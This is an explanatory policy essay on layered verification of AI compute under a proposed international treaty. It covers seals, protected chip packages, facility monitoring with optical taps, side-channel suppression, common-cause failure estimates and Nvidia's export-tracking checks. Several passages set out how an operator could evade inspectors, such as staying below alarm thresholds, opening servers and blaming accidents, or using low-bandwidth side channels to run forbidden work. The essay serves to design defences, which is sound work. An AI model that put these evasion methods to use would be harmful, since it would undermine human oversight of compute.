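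Routine inspectors will have to resolve most cases, because challenge inspections are limited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, allows challenge inspections of suspected sites on credible information, but no more than 20 a year in any country unless the treaty's executive council agrees to change the limit. A single hall with 30 false alarms a year could use up a country's whole allowance.

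Several anomalies together can suggest tampering even when a single one wouldn't. If accidents damage 20 of the hall's seals a year, they should damage three or more in about a quarter of months, but six or more in only about one month every 11 years. The parties could agree to investigate formally whenever six or more seals are damaged in a month. But an operator that knows the threshold could open two or three servers a month and blame accidents, passing the limit of ten within half a year. Inspectors should therefore examine every server with a damaged seal. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter an operator from building up a large violation out of small ones.

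The parties should also agree beforehand how much one bad result will change their estimates. In an example from *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models (2013)*, engineers with two redundant components start out believing that at least 80 percent of failures will affect only one component. With the prior strength used in the paper, one failure of both components lowers that figure to 40 percent. If the engineers gave their initial belief ten times the weight, the same event would lower it only to 73 percent. Neither weight is wrong, but after an anomaly the operator will favor the larger one and a suspicious verifier will favor the smaller.

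The American nuclear regulation does not require every alarm to end in a finding of guilt or innocence. A facility has a fixed period to resolve an alarm by finding a clerical error that clearly caused it, identifying another cause, or substantiating that no material is missing. If it fails, it must telephone the regulator within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday. A treaty could use the same approach. If the alarm was still unresolved when the period ended, the server would stay in quarantine and the case would pass to the joint commission.

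## Choosing a combination of layers

To protect the hall, the parties to the treaty could buy accelerators with protected packages and rely on remote attestation. They could instead keep ordinary accelerators and seal the servers or racks around them. Or they could assume that any chip in the hall may be compromised, and have the verifier monitor the building and everything that enters or leaves it. With enough time and money, they could do all three.

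| | Protected packages | Sealed servers | Monitored facility | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert operator | Exposes changes to the chip, but not to the host or the wiring | Exposes the opening of a server | Exposes undeclared work and missing servers | Exposes all of these |
| Overt operator | Stops chips that need a license | Stops nothing if the chips can run elsewhere | Gives a warning | Stops licensed chips, which also lose a key if someone opens the server |
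| What the parts share | Chip design, factory, root keys | Enclosure design, sensors, supplier | Verifier's staff, side-channel defenses | Possibly all of these |
| Retrofit | No | Yes, once someone has solved cooling and testing | Yes | In stages |
| Repair | Replace the whole package | Open the enclosure under escort | Check every part that comes in | All of these steps |
| Main cost | New accelerators | Enclosures and spare servers | Guards and inspectors | All of these |

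### Protected packages or sealed servers

The hall's claim about open seizure allows no more than 5 percent of the accelerators, or 200, to run without the verifier's consent after a year. Of the three single designs, only protected packages could meet it, and only if each chip needs a license that the verifier renews. The lock would also have to be much stronger than in the earlier example, where the state's ten machines could unlock 16 accelerators a day and would reach 200 in 13 days. Unlocking each accelerator would have to take about 292 machine-hours, instead of ten, to hold the state to 200 in a year.

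Sealed servers do much worse against an overt operator, because ordinary accelerators work without the enclosure's key. If each lid takes ten minutes to open, one team could open all 1,000 servers in 167 hours and then move the accelerators to unprotected servers. The design works against this operator only if opening the enclosure also disables the chips, which requires a lock or fuses in the chips.

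An enclosure protects more from a covert operator than a package does, because it also surrounds the host processor and the wiring between chips. This matters most for model weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, so their SL5 draft extends tamper protection beyond the root of trust to every place where such data is readable. The draft lets each organization choose sensors and responses based on its own risk assessment, so it doesn't specify which boundaries to combine.

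Petrie and Aarne argue for combining a protected chip package with a larger enclosure because the enclosure keeps tools away from the chip. Against an attacker with a laboratory, this argument holds only if opening the enclosure erases a key that the package needs. The parties should therefore buy a package and enclosure that are connected in this way.

Baker and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on the chip alone. A hardware security expert told them that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module it had got hold of, meaning a chip or part of a chip dedicated to security. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. More fundamentally, the same chip does the work and reports on it, so better security can mean a slower chip or a later release. Manufacturers also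 usually can't repair flaws in silicon after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing the hall's 4,000 would cost $120 million. Baker and colleagues still think existing chip features may be secure enough.

A flawed enclosure would probably be cheaper to replace than a flawed chip, since the accelerators inside remain usable. But nobody can price one yet because, according to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures.

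### Treating every chip as untrusted

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, Cankaya argues for monitoring the facility instead. The argument starts from the claim that a state can't prove that a chip designed or made by a rival has no backdoor. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. The draft therefore advises the field to give mutually trusted processors a much lower priority. Each side would trust only its own devices, and the devices would check one another.

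In simplified form, the system works like this:

1. The verifier divides the hall into groups of servers and allows each group to communicate with the outside only through monitored optical fibers. A passive splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two fibers, sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a device that records traffic.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the traffic changes. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator receives a copy of the same signal and can check that nothing else is leaving.
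3. The operator stores the original traffic. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data center.
4. At least three computers from different supply chains rerun the work and check it against the treaty's rules. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and any disagreement starts an investigation.

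Both sides can examine the splitters under a microscope, because glass contains no logic that could hide a backdoor. The heavy computing can run on untrusted accelerators. A small trusted device sends them the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so a compromised accelerator lacks the answer it would need to fake.

Random checks keep the work manageable. If 300 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the records are false, whether the hall produced a million records or a billion.

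An altered accelerator matters only if it does undeclared work. The system's claim about secret violations would therefore have to change from a limit of 40 altered accelerators to a limit on undeclared work, such as the amount 40 accelerators could do.

Cankaya accepts seals and enclosure PUFs as helpful additions but doesn't want them to be the only protection against tampering. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards must watch the installation while it is in use. All the taps depend on this monitoring, because an operator that can reach them unobserved can attack every one. If the three computers in the isolated room use the same software to replay the work, one flaw could also make all three approve a false record.

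The draft assumes that every party wants to keep its cheating secret. A state that stopped caring about secrecy could disconnect the taps, send the guards away and have 4,000 unrestricted accelerators the same day. Even against a covert operator, many details remain open, including how to install and power the taps securely and how to send out an alarm if the devices disagree. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections and calls the section on attackers underdeveloped.

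### Closing the side channels

The taps are useful only if information can't go around them. A side channel is any path other than the permitted one, such as radio waves, a hidden fiber, or vibrations in a cooling pipe. An operator with a good side channel could send forbidden work to the accelerators and collect the results without the taps recording anything. Cankaya says the architecture "critically relies" on intercepting communication, so a side channel could defeat the whole design.

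Blocking every signal would be very expensive. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second instead. It uses a standard result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information, in bits per second. B is the width of its frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

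The defender can weaken the signal with a sheet-metal enclosure around a group of racks and add noise with a jammer. The verifier generates the noise and can subtract it from its own sensor's readings, so the jammer does not hide the operator's signals from the verifier. Inspectors look for equipment with no legitimate use in a server, such as ultrasonic transmitters.

Power cables are harder to deal with because a filter has to let the power through. By MIRI's figures, the 64 cables feeding a group of eight racks could still carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits of data per second after commercial filtering. Jamming could reduce this to tens of bits per second for each cable, or a few kilobits per second in all.

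Whether a channel of a few kilobits per second is harmless depends on the violation. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the same channel could carry 54 megabytes a day, or tens of thousands of pages of text, which is enough to ask a model questions and receive its answers. Cankaya considers secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch.

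The verifier would need other evidence against that. Cankaya suggests comparing the hall's declared work with what its hardware could have done in the same time, and periodically filling the accelerators' memory with random data to erase anything hidden there. Erasing the working memory of a group of racks would take tens of minutes, and erasing its drives would take hours.

The parts for this defense are cheap. MIRI estimates that they cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $4 million each, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' value. If the hall's servers are NVL72 trays, they fill 56 racks worth $224 million, and the parts would cost between $245,000 and about $1 million.

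Inspections and staff would cost far more. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, or 18 percent of the hall. It would have about a 90 percent chance of finding hidden equipment only if a fifth of the racks contained some. The verifier of a single hall should X-ray most equipment and take apart only cheap components. Cankaya suggests that the isolated computers might fit into three racks. If each rack cost as much as one of the hall's, the three would add about 5 percent to the cost of this hall, but only 0.2 percent to the cost of a site with 100,000 accelerators.

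These estimates come from three weeks of research. MIRI expects states to want to build a prototype and attack it before they trust such a design. MIRI is also unsure whether the inspector or the operator has the advantage when the operator can hide equipment deep inside ordinary components.

### Stacking complete methods

Baker and colleagues use the word "layer" for something broader than a tamper boundary. Each of their layers is a set of methods that could verify an entire agreement without the others. They propose six, which rely on security features in the chips, taps on the network, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. To be complete, a layer has to do four things:

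- confirm that the operator did the work it declared
- check that this work followed the rules
- find undeclared work in known data centers
- find hidden data centers

The layers have different strengths, which is the reason for combining them. Chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence. Taps and sensors have wider margins of error, but inspectors can add them to existing hardware and both sides can examine them. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology and could start quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work.

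A rational cheater will exploit whichever of the four tasks the verifier is weakest at, so another boundary that strengthens a different task would be wasted. Suppose the verifier would detect 97 percent of undeclared work in the hall but only 60 percent of hidden data centers. Its overall chance of catching a violation is then about 60 percent, and a fourth boundary around the hall wouldn't raise that chance.

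Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent," but they also list weaknesses shared by the technical layers, which all depend on software, firmware and hardware from many untrusted suppliers. They suggest that the layers may be able to share solutions, such as heavily tested open-source components. That would save money, but a flaw in a shared component could affect several layers. The taps and the analog sensors could also send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, and compromising those computers would defeat both.

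Whistleblowing and interviews depend on many of the same employees. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent with 287 people and about 10 percent with ten. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful against a large forbidden training run than against ten technicians who alter 11 servers. Their value could also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

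Unlike an additional sensor, personnel layers can become more effective as the technical layers get stronger. Defeating sophisticated hardware usually takes more people than defeating simple hardware, and each of them might talk.

### What a fourth layer adds

Baker and colleagues would add complete methods, and Cankaya would remove the need to trust particular chips. We can compare these approaches using the common-cause formula. As before, suppose that the hall has three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time, and that a common cause defeats all three 1 percent of the time.

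| Change | Chance that all layers fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.10% | |
| Halve one layer's own failure rate | 1.05% | 4.5% |
| Add a fourth layer that the common cause also defeats | 1.01% | 8% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 0.60% | 45% |
| Add a fourth layer that the common cause can't affect | 0.11% | 90% |

Halving the probability of the common cause reduces the overall risk more than five times as much as adding a fourth layer of the usual kind. The 1 percent estimate doesn't have to be exact for this ranking to hold, because the fourth layer would be the better choice only if the common cause had a probability below about 0.18 percent. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely enough to rely on its being that low.

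A layer that the common cause can't affect would be better still, but the designer has to know that the layer is separate. If the designer isn't sure, adding the layer reduces joint failure more than halving the common cause does only if the layer has at least a 46 percent chance of being unaffected by that cause. A second enclosure from the same supplier probably wouldn't reach 46 percent, but an optical tap that the verifier built and installed might.

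### An order of work

The designer should therefore first use the dependency graph described earlier to find elements that the layers share. Removing these is often cheaper than adding a layer. For example, the verifier can check each layer's signature directly instead of accepting the host's summary, the cameras can run on a separate power supply, and separate teams can inspect different layers. The search also shows which shared causes of failure a new layer would have to avoid.

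The next step is to add a layer that differs from the existing ones in four ways. The table gives examples for a hall that already has sealed servers with a conductive mesh in their walls.

| What should differ | Addition that shares a weakness | Better addition |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Alarm desk that the operator staffs | Cameras whose footage only the verifier can sign |
| Physical principle | Another conductive mesh | Optical taps on the network |
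| Supplier | Rack enclosure from the same company | Seals from a company in a third country |
| Timing | Checks only during repairs | Continuous recording, with inspections on random dates |

An added layer that differs from the existing ones in only one respect may still be worthwhile, but the designer should not count it as independent. The nuclear inspectors' rule for dual containment and surveillance mainly concerns how each device can fail. The rule here is stricter because it also covers who controls a layer and when the layer operates, since an operator can bribe a guard or wait for a maintenance window.

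Improving individual layers is the lowest priority, unless one of them is so weak that it adds almost no protection. In the example, halving one layer's failure rate reduces joint failure by only 4.5 percent, though a manufacturer might find this the easiest improvement to sell.

Combining all three designs can also make some layers less effective. Protected packages encrypt the data they send out, but Baker and colleagues note that network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key. One compromise they suggest is to leave the chips' confidential computing features off in normal operation and test them occasionally on a few machines. Another is to disclose keys only to computers the operator oversees, but those computers would then need strong protection too.

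Jammers may cause a similar conflict. A powerful radio jammer aimed at the racks could disturb tamper sensors that use radio waves inside the servers, unless the server cases block the noise. The designer should test the layers together before relying on the protection of each.

### What the parties could have, and when

In theory, monitoring the facility is the quickest option. Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to be ready in weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. No one has yet tested a complete prototype by attacking it.

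Protection against the most capable states is likely to take longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that coordinated effort could improve the security of model weights in some ways fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Scher and Thiergart say that protecting weights against the strongest states could take many years, which they consider a reason to start early.

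Some of the necessary products don't exist yet. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security, confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for model weights came eighth. They see a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and systems that organizations can use every day. The industry also lacks a common format for checking the security of different makers' processors and accelerators, and a verifier of protected packages would need one.

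Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over frontier AI work. If a manufacturer started on protected accelerators at the end of 2026, they would reach that point roughly between 2030 and 2034. A treaty that began sooner would have to rely on something else until then.

For the hall, the parties could begin with verifier-controlled cameras, an inventory and seals, then add taps and side-channel defenses once a prototype had survived serious attacks. Sealed enclosures could follow once someone had shown they work with the hall's cooling system. The operator would introduce protected packages as it replaced its accelerators, and the verifier could then connect them to the enclosures. Until that last stage, the hall would have no real protection against an open seizure. The parties should say so in the treaty, because the number of layers could give a false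 impression of security.

A company defending its own model weights should add layers in a different order. It already controls the building, so guards and restricted rooms are useful from the start, and it has no reason to share keys with a foreign verifier. Sealed servers and confidential computing would help protect the weights from employees and intruders while the company waited for better chips.

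### Nvidia's two checks

Export controls are a current example of a two-layer scheme. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of their chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still where they should be. The US Commerce Department will be able to audit the results of the remote checks.

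It helps that the two checks work in different ways. Software can report often and from many places at once, while a visitor can notice an empty rack even if the software still reports that the chips are there. However, both checks are meant to catch smuggling, and neither is a tamper boundary. A visitor who counts accelerators may not recognize an altered one.

A single visit soon after delivery shows that the chips arrived, but a buyer could move them the following week. Repeated visits on unpredictable dates would also give evidence that the chips had stayed.

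The larger weakness is that one company runs both checks. Nvidia designs the chips, supplies the tracking tool, sends the inspectors and earns money from the customers it inspects. As an invented example, suppose each check misses 10 percent of diverted shipments, and there is also a 5 percent chance of a problem that makes both fail, such as a false customer record or reluctance to accuse an important buyer. Both checks would then miss about 6 percent of diverted shipments, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. If an outside inspector with its own records made the visits, so that the shared problem affected only the software, the figure would fall to about 1.5 percent. This change would need no new technology.

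Nvidia has added a chief compliance officer, who reports to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, and its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The government audits add an outside check to this internal oversight. They would be more independent if the auditors sometimes visited sites themselves instead of relying on the company's results.

The tool's coverage is also limited. CBS News reports that it covers more than 100,000 data center graphics processors. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million in 2023 alone, so 100,000 would be less than 3 percent of that year's total. A smuggler can choose a customer that doesn't have to use the tool.

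Neither check detects a prohibited customer remotely using a chip that is in its authorized location. Some Chinese companies already rent computing power from overseas data centers with Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over such rentals. The verifier would still need to know who was using the chips, which it can't learn from their location.

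The Chip Security Act would make part of Nvidia's program mandatory. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. It was still a bill in November 2026. The Standard reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defense bill, and that Huang's testimony to three congressional committees could influence how hard they pushed. If it passed, more chips would be tracked, but chipmakers would still be responsible for watching their own customers.
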